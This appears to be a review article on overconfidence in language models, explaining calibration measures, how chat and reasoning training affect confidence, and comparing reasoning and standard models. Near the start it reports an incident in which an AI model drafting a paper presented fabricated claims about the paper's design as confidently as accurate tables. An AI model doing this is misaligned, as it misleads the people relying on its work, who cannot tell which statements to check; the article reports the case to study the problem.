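# Overconfidence in language models and the effect of reasoning training

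## What is a high-confidence error, and what is reasoning training?

A language model is overconfident when its answers sound more certain than their accuracy justifies. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. A high-confidence error is a wrong answer that the model gives with confidence above a stated threshold, such as 90%. Since 2024, developers have been releasing reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before the answer and can solve many problems that earlier models could not. Published findings conflict on whether reasoning models also make fewer high-confidence errors, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the errors are counted.

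In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes errors made by Fable 5, an Anthropic model, while it was helping to draft that paper. The model produced accurate tables from the result files but also made three unsupported claims about the paper's design. One was that the paper had no test built on long chains of look-ups, when it did. The tone was the same for the true tables and the false claims, and Sánchez caught the problem only by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the source documents. When challenged, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is one self-reported incident, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show why they are harmful, since a reader could not tell from the replies which sentences to check.

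A wrong answer does less damage when the model sounds unsure, because the user knows to check it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, imagine two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, a user knows which answers to check. If the other sounds equally sure throughout, the user must check everything or accept the errors. People tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and to double-check a right one that sounds unsure. The same problem arises in software that chains several models together, since the confidence of one step often determines whether the system acts, asks a human or stops. A model that hedges on every answer doesn't help either, because users still can't tell which answers to check. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points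 out that without reliable confidence estimates, users may also doubt accurate answers.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Calling an error "high-confidence" requires a numerical measure of confidence. Researchers measure confidence in four main ways, and the same answer can score high on one measure and low on another.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state, with its answer, the probability that it is right. Papers usually call this verbalized confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked for a number between 0 and 100. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models pick one of ten bands running from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Asking works on any model, including commercial ones whose internals are closed, takes almost no extra computation,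 and gives a result that an ordinary user could see. However, the number shifts with the wording of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a bad number is also ambiguous, because the model may have no usable internal signal of its own reliability, or it may have one but fail to put it into words.

Answer-token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its final answer. At every step a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

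p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token T | all earlier tokens)

where every factor also depends on the question. A product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually correct for length, and they don't all do it the same way. Take an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. The raw product is 0.36. The geometric mean, which Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use, is 0.60, and the plain average, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use, is 0.65.

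A deeper problem is that these probabilities depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, so the same answers went from looking underconfident to looking overconfident. With a reasoning model, the preceding text includes all of its working, which has typically reached an answer already, so the model may give the final tokens a probability near 1 whether or not the working is sound. Many companies also don't release token probabilities for their reasoning models, which is why Mei and colleagues had to rely on stated confidence.

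A third approach is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the output, and see how often the answers agree. In the notation of *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), slightly simplified, the confidence in an answer *a* after *m* samples is

c(a) = (number of samples that match a) / m

so 15 matching answers out of 20 give a confidence of 75%. This needs no access to the internals, but it multiplies the computing bill by the number of samples. It also measures consistency, which is a different thing from correctness. A model that makes the same mistake 19 times in 20 gets a score of 95% for it. That worry may be sharper for reasoning models: *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning switched on than off, in all ten of its comparisons.

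Finally, researchers can bypass the output and read the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to each token. They collect many answers, label each one right or wrong, and train a small classifier (a probe) to predict the label from the activations. In its simplest form, the linear probe that Damani and colleagues describe, this is

confidence = σ(θ · φ)

where φ is the list of activations, θ is a list of learned weights and σ is a function that squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A probe requires access to the model's internals and a supply of labelled answers, and it may need retraining whenever the model changes. Its attraction is that the activations can hold information that the words don't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes separated right from wrong answers fairly well on questions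 where stated confidence was close to useless.

A statement such as "the model was 80% confident" is hard to interpret without knowing how confidence was measured, because different methods can give different figures. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three estimators to the same written reasoning, one based on token probabilities, one on activations and one on repeated sampling. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, the averages were 0.61, 0.82 and 0.70 respectively. Some of the difference is due to scale, because the token-based figure is a rescaled logarithm, not a probability of being right.

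Models also signal doubt without giving a number, either by hedging or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or responding "I don't know". Abstentions need a separate count because they are neither correct answers nor confident errors.

### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because whether a single answer is right or wrong can't show whether 80% was the right level of confidence.

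The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into groups (bins) with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, and the sum runs over the groups. An ECE of zero is perfect. If a model states 90% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them, its ECE is 0.20.

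A model that gets 70% of questions right and attaches "70%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so 0.20 can mean too much confidence or too little, and it depends on the choice of bins, which authors seldom justify. The biggest problem for comparing two generations of models, which Mei and colleagues stress, is that high accuracy masks overconfidence. If a model always states very high confidence, its ECE falls as its accuracy rises, even if the way it expresses doubt hasn't changed.

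The Brier score works on individual answers. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% adds 0.9025 to the sum, a wrong answer at 60% adds 0.36, and a right answer at 95% adds only 0.0025. So confident errors dominate the total, as one might want them to.

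Squaring also means that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is lowest only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) uses the Brier score for this reason to compare the stated confidence of 15 leading models.

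The Brier score's weakness is that it combines several things into one number. A model can lower its score by answering more questions correctly, by stating confidence levels closer to its actual accuracy, or by separating its correct answers from its wrong ones more sharply, and the score alone doesn't show which of these happened. The 70% model described earlier has a perfect ECE and a Brier score of 0.21. Another model could get the same score with much higher accuracy and much worse calibration.

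Separation is the business of AUROC (the name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from signal detection). It is a probability:

AUROC = P(confidence of a random right answer > confidence of a random wrong answer)

with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence: AUROC is how often the bet wins. At 0.5 the confidence carries no information and at 1 it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

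AUROC depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers, not on how high the scores are. A model that gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC, yet a reader who trusts the 98% will be misled every time, because every answer marked 98% is wrong. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the opposite example of a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 but which could still rank its answers perfectly. For this reason, careful studies report AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score. *CALIBER* (2026) notes the converse, that confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to distinguish successes from failures.

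### Counting the confident errors themselves

None of these scores is a count of high-confidence errors. To get one, a researcher fixes a threshold and sorts every answer twice, by whether it is right and by whether its confidence clears the threshold. That gives four classes, and *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) treats "wrong, high confidence" as a class of its own in just this way. But a count has to be a share of something, and there are three sensible things to divide by:

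- The confident-error rate is high-confidence errors as a share of all questions.
- The error rate among confident answers is the share of high-confidence answers that are wrong.
- The confident share of errors is the share of wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

These are different, though they sound almost interchangeable, as an invented example shows. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each states either 95% or 60% confidence with every answer. Answers at 95% count as confident.

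| Answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, at 95% | 550 | 790 |
| Right, at 60% | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong, at 95% | 300 | 190 |
| Wrong, at 60% | 100 | 10 |

Model A gets 600 answers right and 400 wrong, and Model B gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Model A gives 850 answers at 95% confidence, of which 550 are right, so its accuracy on them is 64.7% and the gap is 30.3 points. It gives the other 150 at 60% confidence, of which 50 are right, so its accuracy on them is 33.3% and the gap is 26.7 points. Its ECE is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, 0.85 × 0.303 + 0.15 × 0.267 = 0.298. The same calculation for Model B gives 0.98 × 0.144 + 0.02 × 0.100 = 0.143. The other measures can also be calculated from the counts.

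| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.298 | 0.143 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.316 | 0.179 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.583 | 0.519 |
| Confident-error rate | 30% | 19% |
| Error rate among confident answers | 35% | 19% |
| Confident share of errors | 75% | 95% |

Model B is clearly better by four of the six measures. Its 95% answers are wrong about one time in five, compared with more than one time in three for Model A. But when Model B is wrong, it is nearly always fully confident. Confident errors fall from 300 in Model A to 190 in Model B, while hesitant errors fall from 100 to 10. Because the improvement removed a much larger share of the hesitant errors, AUROC drops almost to chance level.

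Suppose an office sends every answer given with 60% confidence to a human checker. With Model A, the checker reviews 150 answers and catches 100 of the model's 400 mistakes. With Model B, the checker reviews 20 answers and catches 10 of 200 mistakes. Model B leaves fewer uncaught errors (190 against 300), which is what most people would care about, but the checker catches only 5% of its mistakes, compared with 25% of Model A's. A model can therefore make fewer confident errors even though its errors are harder to spot.

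Model B's average confidence is also higher than Model A's, at 94.3% against 89.8%. Its ECE is half of Model A's because more of its answers are right.

Published figures mix these rates, sometimes under similar names. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, put 532 yes-or-no factual questions to a standard OpenAI model and found a confident-error rate of 21.1%, meaning that 21.1% of all answers were wrong and had a confidence above 80%. Since 36.1% of the answers were wrong, the confident share of errors was about 58%. Sánchez reports that 72% of the wrong answers from six leading models carried a stated confidence of 80 or more. This is a confident share of errors, so it is not comparable with Okutomi's 21.1%. Sánchez's tables also have a "confident wrong" column, which uses no confidence threshold and counts wrong answers that the model gave before its search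 budget ran out.

Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong because of their format. A provisional regrading lowered the 72% to about 50%.

The choice of threshold also affects the share of errors that count as high-confidence. When Sánchez gave Fable 5 only the documents it needed, the model answered 123 times and was wrong 13 times. According to the published counts, 5 of the 13 errors (38%) had a stated confidence of 90 or above, and 12 (92%) had 80 or above. Thirteen errors are too few to conclude anything about the model, but they show why a rate means very little without its threshold.

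Abstention makes the confident-error rate especially hard to interpret, because a model can lower it just by answering fewer questions. When Okutomi allowed the model to abstain on questions it judged too vague, the rate dropped from 21.1% to 2.8%, but the model answered only 43% of the questions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the unanswered questions mattered.

### How developers train a model to reason

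Every model discussed here begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Further training turns a base model into a standard model, a chat model that follows instructions but does not reason at length before answering. Reasoning training is a different kind of further training that produces a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before its answer. This intermediate text includes calculations, candidate answers and rechecks. Well-known early reasoning models include o1 from OpenAI and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

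A standard model will also write a chain of thought if asked. Mei and colleagues used a prompt that opens "Analyze step by step", and similar instructions have raised the accuracy of standard models for years. Such a prompt changes the input but not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The resulting chain usually goes fairly directly from question to answer. According to Yoon and colleagues, reasoning models write longer chains in which they also try alternative approaches, verify intermediate results, backtrack, and use many phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" that are rare in the output of standard models. Because this behavior is built into the weights, a reasoning model writes this way without being told to, and Mei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts made little difference to it.

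The main way to instil the habit is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers take questions with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several attempts at a question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The checking program compares the final answer with the reference and returns a reward:

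R = 1 if the answer matches the reference, and 0 otherwise

The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more likely and attempts like the unrewarded ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Damani and colleagues adapted, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If three of eight attempts are right, those three become more likely and the other five less likely. Over many thousands of questions, this favours patterns of working that tend to end in correct answers, without anyone having to write the working by hand.

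That formula does not include the model's confidence. A correct answer scores 1 whether the model guessed it or derived it carefully, and an abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. This is why some suspect that RLVR encourages confident guessing.

Distillation is a cheaper way to train a reasoning model. Developers collect chains of thought from an existing reasoning model and train another, often smaller, model to reproduce them token by token, using the same kind of supervised training that teaches a base model to predict text. Gani and colleagues tested one such model, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from the chains of a much larger version of DeepSeek's R1. A distilled model can pick up its teacher's manner of reasoning, including words like "maybe" and "wait", without ever being rewarded for a right answer. Some reasoning models are trained both ways. QwQ-32B, the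 model with the three different confidence readings above, went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning. If reward and imitation affect confidence differently, a study that groups all of these together as "reasoning models" will average over the difference.

Studies also differ in what they compare a reasoning model with. Yoon and colleagues compared each one with a standard model built on the same base, for example R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Damani and colleagues applied RLVR directly to a base model and measured the change from that model. A reasoning model could be better calibrated than the standard model but worse calibrated than the base model they share, because the training that turns the base model into the standard model may itself change calibration.

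Some newer models can answer in both styles with a single set of weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought, and a non-thinking mode, which the software triggers by inserting an empty block where the chain would go. Other models have low, medium and high settings or a token budget for the chain. Such models are useful to researchers because the modes share weights, so any difference between them must come from what the model writes before answering. But those weights have been through reasoning training, so Qwen3 in non-thinking mode is not quite a standard model. Comparing its two modes measures the effect of writing the chain, but not any effect the training had on both modes.

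## Why are standard chat models overconfident to begin with?

A base model's probabilities are usually fairly well calibrated when it answers directly. Much of the overconfidence in standard chat models appears later, when developers train the base model to follow instructions and write replies that people like. Researchers compare reasoning models with both kinds.

### Why text prediction produces calibrated probabilities

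Developers train a base model by showing it text and penalizing it when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

Like the Brier score, this loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose a model answers a set of two-choice questions, putting 70% on its top answer every time but getting only 60% of them right. Its average loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so it tends to remove such gaps between confidence and accuracy.

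Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found early evidence that this works in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave multiple-choice questions to base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and measured the probability the models assigned to each answer letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But the format mattered a good deal. The models needed to see the lettered options before choosing, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

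A multiple-choice letter is a single token, so it is not very surprising that training on single tokens leads to calibrated probabilities for letters. Calibration on open questions is harder to explain. A model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the loss treats these as three unrelated strings even though they mean the same thing.

### Calibration over the meanings of answers

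*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, offers an explanation. The researchers measure a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and taking the largest group's share of the total. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest group holds 70% of the answers, that group is correct 70% of the time.

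Suppose the largest group of wordings holds 70% of the probability on some set of questions but is correct on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording in that group by about 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the group's share to 60% and reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that training has already made every correction that is easy for the model to learn. That assumption has some theoretical support but no full proof.

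How easily a model can learn a correction depends on the question, because the model has to start applying the correction at the first token, before it has given any answer. For "What is the capital of France?", it can predict from the question alone that nearly all its answers will amount to "Paris", however they begin. For a long arithmetic problem, it usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working. Calibration therefore depends on whether the model can predict, from the question alone, which answers it will give and how often. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct, so a model that knows little about a subject can still be calibrated if its guesses are spread out enough to reflect that.

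Three predictions follow:

- Calibration should emerge from text-prediction training alone, provided that the model answers directly.
- Reinforcement learning can break calibration, because the argument relies on the cross-entropy loss and reinforcement learning uses a different objective.
- Chain of thought can break calibration, because the model can't foresee its final answer before writing the chain.

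The last two are weaker than the first. They cover cases where the theory gives no reason to expect calibration, but a model could still be calibrated in those cases, and the theory doesn't predict whether a miscalibrated model will be overconfident or underconfident.

To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones.

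Many of the instruction-trained models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised training on example conversations, and one that had direct preference optimization (DPO) after the supervised training. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two did better. This fits the theory, since pretraining and supervised training both use the cross-entropy loss and DPO doesn't.

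Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately became underconfident when they used chain of thought. On GSM8K, the most common answer across the 50 chains was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the answers. Instruction-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. So chain of thought doesn't make a model overconfident by itself, at least on this measure.

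Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They took five Qwen2.5 base models and trained a small add-on for each one to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the spread of final answers the model would give. They did this for three answer styles, making 15 cases. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well and high where it predicted badly, which was mainly in the chain-of-thought cases. This gives the theory some support, but 15 cases from one model family and one dataset can't settle it.

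The theory covers confidence measured by sampling and makes no claim about stated confidence. It also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. A base model learns to match that text whether or not it is true, so it can confidently repeat a misconception that people often repeat. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on it, but their questions listed the correct answer among the options.

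### What changes after chat training

The best-known comparison of a model before and after chat training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each answer option with how often that option was correct. The base model was "highly calibrated", but calibration was significantly worse after later training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, so the drop in calibration probably doesn't come from lost knowledge. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B. The base model was well calibrated on MMLU, while its post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

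In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. They then adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, this objective gives the model no reason to keep its probabilities honest. Suppose answer A earns a score of 0.6 and answer B earns 0.4. A model that gives A with probability q has an expected score of

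0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q = 1. The best policy is to give answer A every time, even though it is only slightly better. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits this effect without removing it.

Kadavath and colleagues saw this in a brief experiment with an RLHF model, which looked very miscalibrated. They largely fixed its calibration on three different evaluations by raising the temperature setting to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities. For example, a two-way split of 99% to 1% becomes about 86% to 14%. That the same setting worked on all three evaluations suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence fairly uniformly and left the underlying information intact. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature setting can't undo.

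### Reward models that prefer confident replies

Reward models can also favour confidence directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made two copies of each reply in a standard test set for reward models, adding a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score as better, even for replies that people had rejected.

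The effect of RLHF on stated confidence is less clear from their results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly very high ones after it. Leng and colleagues conclude that RLHF made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons in their own table. On GSM8K with chain of thought, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts average confidence at about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. ECE therefore improved because more of the answers were right. Since this model was already extremely overconfident before RLHF, biased reward models can't be the only cause.

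A variant of RLHF tests the bias more clearly. Some of its training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored the stated number as well as the answer. On CommonsenseQA, with direct answers, this variant had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.17 and 0.58 after ordinary RLHF. Leng and colleagues then changed the reward to favor high confidence only when the reply itself scored above the recent average. ECE fell to 0.05 with almost no change in accuracy, and AUROC returned to 0.58, about its level before RLHF. The stated numbers were now more realistic on average, but they still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

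### Counting near-certain errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors in five base models and the corresponding chat models, using 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which cover many obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer-token probabilities, with a threshold of 95%. The first two columns of figures below show their confident-error rates, and the last two are calculated from their counts.

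| Model | Confident-error rate, base | Confident-error rate, chat | Error rate among confident answers, base | Error rate among confident answers, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

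If the confidence figures were true probabilities, answers above the threshold would be wrong at most 5% of the time. All five base models meet that standard, but none of the chat models do. The chat models make 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. The range is 10 to 16 without the two Qwen3 chat models, which are hybrids with a thinking mode and so were also trained on reasoning.

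The chat models also tended to repeat their confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each of those questions, 68% of the errors recurred as the same wrong answer. A measure of disagreement between samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, close to chance, in chat models. This problem is worse than the uniform overconfidence that Kadavath and colleagues could correct by adjusting the temperature.

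These figures are approximate because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Mistral-7B's base version has 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in another, and accuracy falls after chat training in the main table but rises in the appendix. But in all of these tables, the chat model makes more confident errors than the base model. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were factual errors.

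Part of the increase comes from the prompt. A chat model normally receives a question inside a template that marks it as a user's turn. When Huang and colleagues removed the template, confident errors dropped from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 637 to 108 in Llama-3-8B and from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B. The base versions made 63, 18 and 92 such errors. Without the template, about half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and 15% in Llama-3-8B. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the overconfidence comes from the changed weights.

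Huang and colleagues measured overconfidence after each stage of training in Tülu 3, a series of openly released models that starts from Llama-3.1-8B. The base model made 63 confident errors. Supervised training raised that number to 258, DPO to 621 and a final round of RLVR to 852. Confident correct answers also increased, from 6% of all questions to 25%, so some of the added confidence was justified. But the error rate among confident answers rose from about 4% to 13%.

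The jump after supervised training is hard to explain with the theory of semantic calibration, since that stage uses the cross-entropy loss. One possible reason is that the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and the example conversations used in supervised training may have little in common with obscure trivia. The two papers also measure confidence differently, but both find that DPO worsens calibration.

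Huang and colleagues blame DPO's loss function. For each pair of replies it is

loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

where Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and away from the other one, β is a positive constant, and σ is the squeezing function also used in linear probes. The loss always gets smaller as Δ grows. There is no point at which the gap is wide enough, so training keeps pushing the replies apart even when the model has no knowledge that would justify it. In an experiment with Mistral-7B, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the preference data to 2,409 after eight. A modified loss that limits the gap brought the figure after eight passes down to 1,559. After a single pass, though, the limit prevented only 39 errors out of 1,630. Unlimited growth of the gap therefore explains what happens in very long DPO runs better than it explains the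 overconfidence of ordinary chat models.

### Base-model and chat-model baselines

Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.018 as a base model and 0.262 as a chat model in Huang and colleagues' main table. If a reasoning model trained from the same base had an ECE of 0.10, its error would be less than half the chat model's but more than five times the base model's.

The choice of baseline often depends on how researchers measure confidence. They can read token probabilities from a base model or sample its answers, but a base model only continues text and may not respond sensibly when asked how sure it is. Studies of stated confidence therefore tend to use chat models as the baseline, and most chat models are overconfident enough that improving on them is not very difficult. Studies that apply RLVR directly to a base model start from much better calibration, so training has more room to make it worse.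 The chat model is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between two assistants, because nobody would use the base model as an assistant. To find out what reasoning training itself does to confidence, a researcher needs to compare the trained model with the same model immediately before that training.

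## Are reasoning models better calibrated than their standard counterparts?

In most direct comparisons, reasoning models' confidence matches their accuracy more closely than standard chat models' confidence does. The advantage is most consistent on mathematics, science and logic, where reasoning models also get many more answers right. On factual questions, long reasoning adds little accuracy, and either type of model can be better calibrated, depending on how hard the questions are and how researchers ask for confidence.

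### Six reasoning models against standard models of the same size

Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. The questions in two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, have short factual answers. The other four sets contain hard multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, split into mathematics and other subjects. Every model received the same instructions to work out an answer, assess how likely it was to be right, and choose one of ten confidence bands. Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1) rarely made this assessment, so the researchers inserted an opening sentence that made them do it.

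Each combination of a reasoning model and a question set counts as one setting, which makes 36. In 33 of them, according to Yoon and colleagues, the reasoning model beat its standard counterpart on every calibration measure. These are some of the results on the factual sets:

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (standard) | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
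| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 73.8% | 0.052 | 47.0% | 0.219 |
| GLM-4 (standard) | 81.4% | 0.084 | 64.0% | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 57.0% | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct (standard) | 71.5% | 0.130 | 51.1% | 0.302 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 45.2% | 0.288 |

On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen has about a third of the ECE of Qwen2.5-Instruct at almost the same accuracy.

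The table leaves out two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, because their published results are identical to three decimal places in every column for all six question sets. Two different models would not produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error. Counting the duplicate once leaves 27 of 30 settings. Qwen2.5-Instruct also had a lower ECE than R1-Distill-Qwen on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (0.094 against 0.105), which would reduce the count to 26 of 30. That difference may well be chance, since the ECE of R1-Distill-Qwen varied with a standard deviation of 0.014 on TriviaQA and 0.021 on NonambigQA when the researchers drew new samples of questions. Neither correction changes the overall picture, but the NeurIPS abstract by Yoon and colleagues still gives 33 of 36.

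GLM-Z1's result on NonambigQA suggests that calibration can improve without higher accuracy. Its accuracy was 7 points lower than GLM-4's, yet its ECE was also lower and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643). If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 89% for GLM-4 and 78% for GLM-Z1. Confidence would then have fallen by more than accuracy did.

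However, the ECE part of that result depends on the ten bands. Yoon and colleagues also asked four of the pairs for a plain probability, such as 0.95. This reversed the order of GLM-Z1 and GLM-4 on NonambigQA, with ECEs of 0.306 and 0.217. All four reasoning models had a lower ECE than their counterparts on TriviaQA, but only one did on NonambigQA. The reasoning model still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons. The researchers consider plain probabilities a poor way to ask for confidence, because calibration generally got worse for both kinds of model. But other studies ask for plain probabilities, so their results may not match those from the ten bands.

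Standard models had the better AUROC in three of the multiple-choice settings. GLM-4 beat GLM-Z1 on both mathematics sets, and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct beat EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the answer format. A standard model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, the model picked the nearest option and stated 85%. A missing answer is a strong sign of a mistake, so these two levels of confidence were enough to rank the answers fairly well. The researchers call this an unearned advantage, which seems a little harsh, since the clue is real and the models responded to it. But open questions wouldn't provide that clue, and 85% is still far too high when the model's own answer isn't among the options. The Brier score penalizes such overconfidence, and the reasoning model had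 the better Brier score in all three settings.

Yoon and colleagues don't report any of the three rates of confident error, but their TriviaQA results put limits on them. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its answers with confidence above 80% (the top two bands), but only 71.8% of all its answers were right. Even if every right answer was a confident one, at least 8% of all questions ended in a confident error. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers over more bands, and above 60% its accuracy closely matched its confidence. So roughly 5% of its answers in the top band and 15% in the next were wrong, and its confident-error rate can't be much above 15%. These limits overlap, so a fall in confident errors is likely but not proven.

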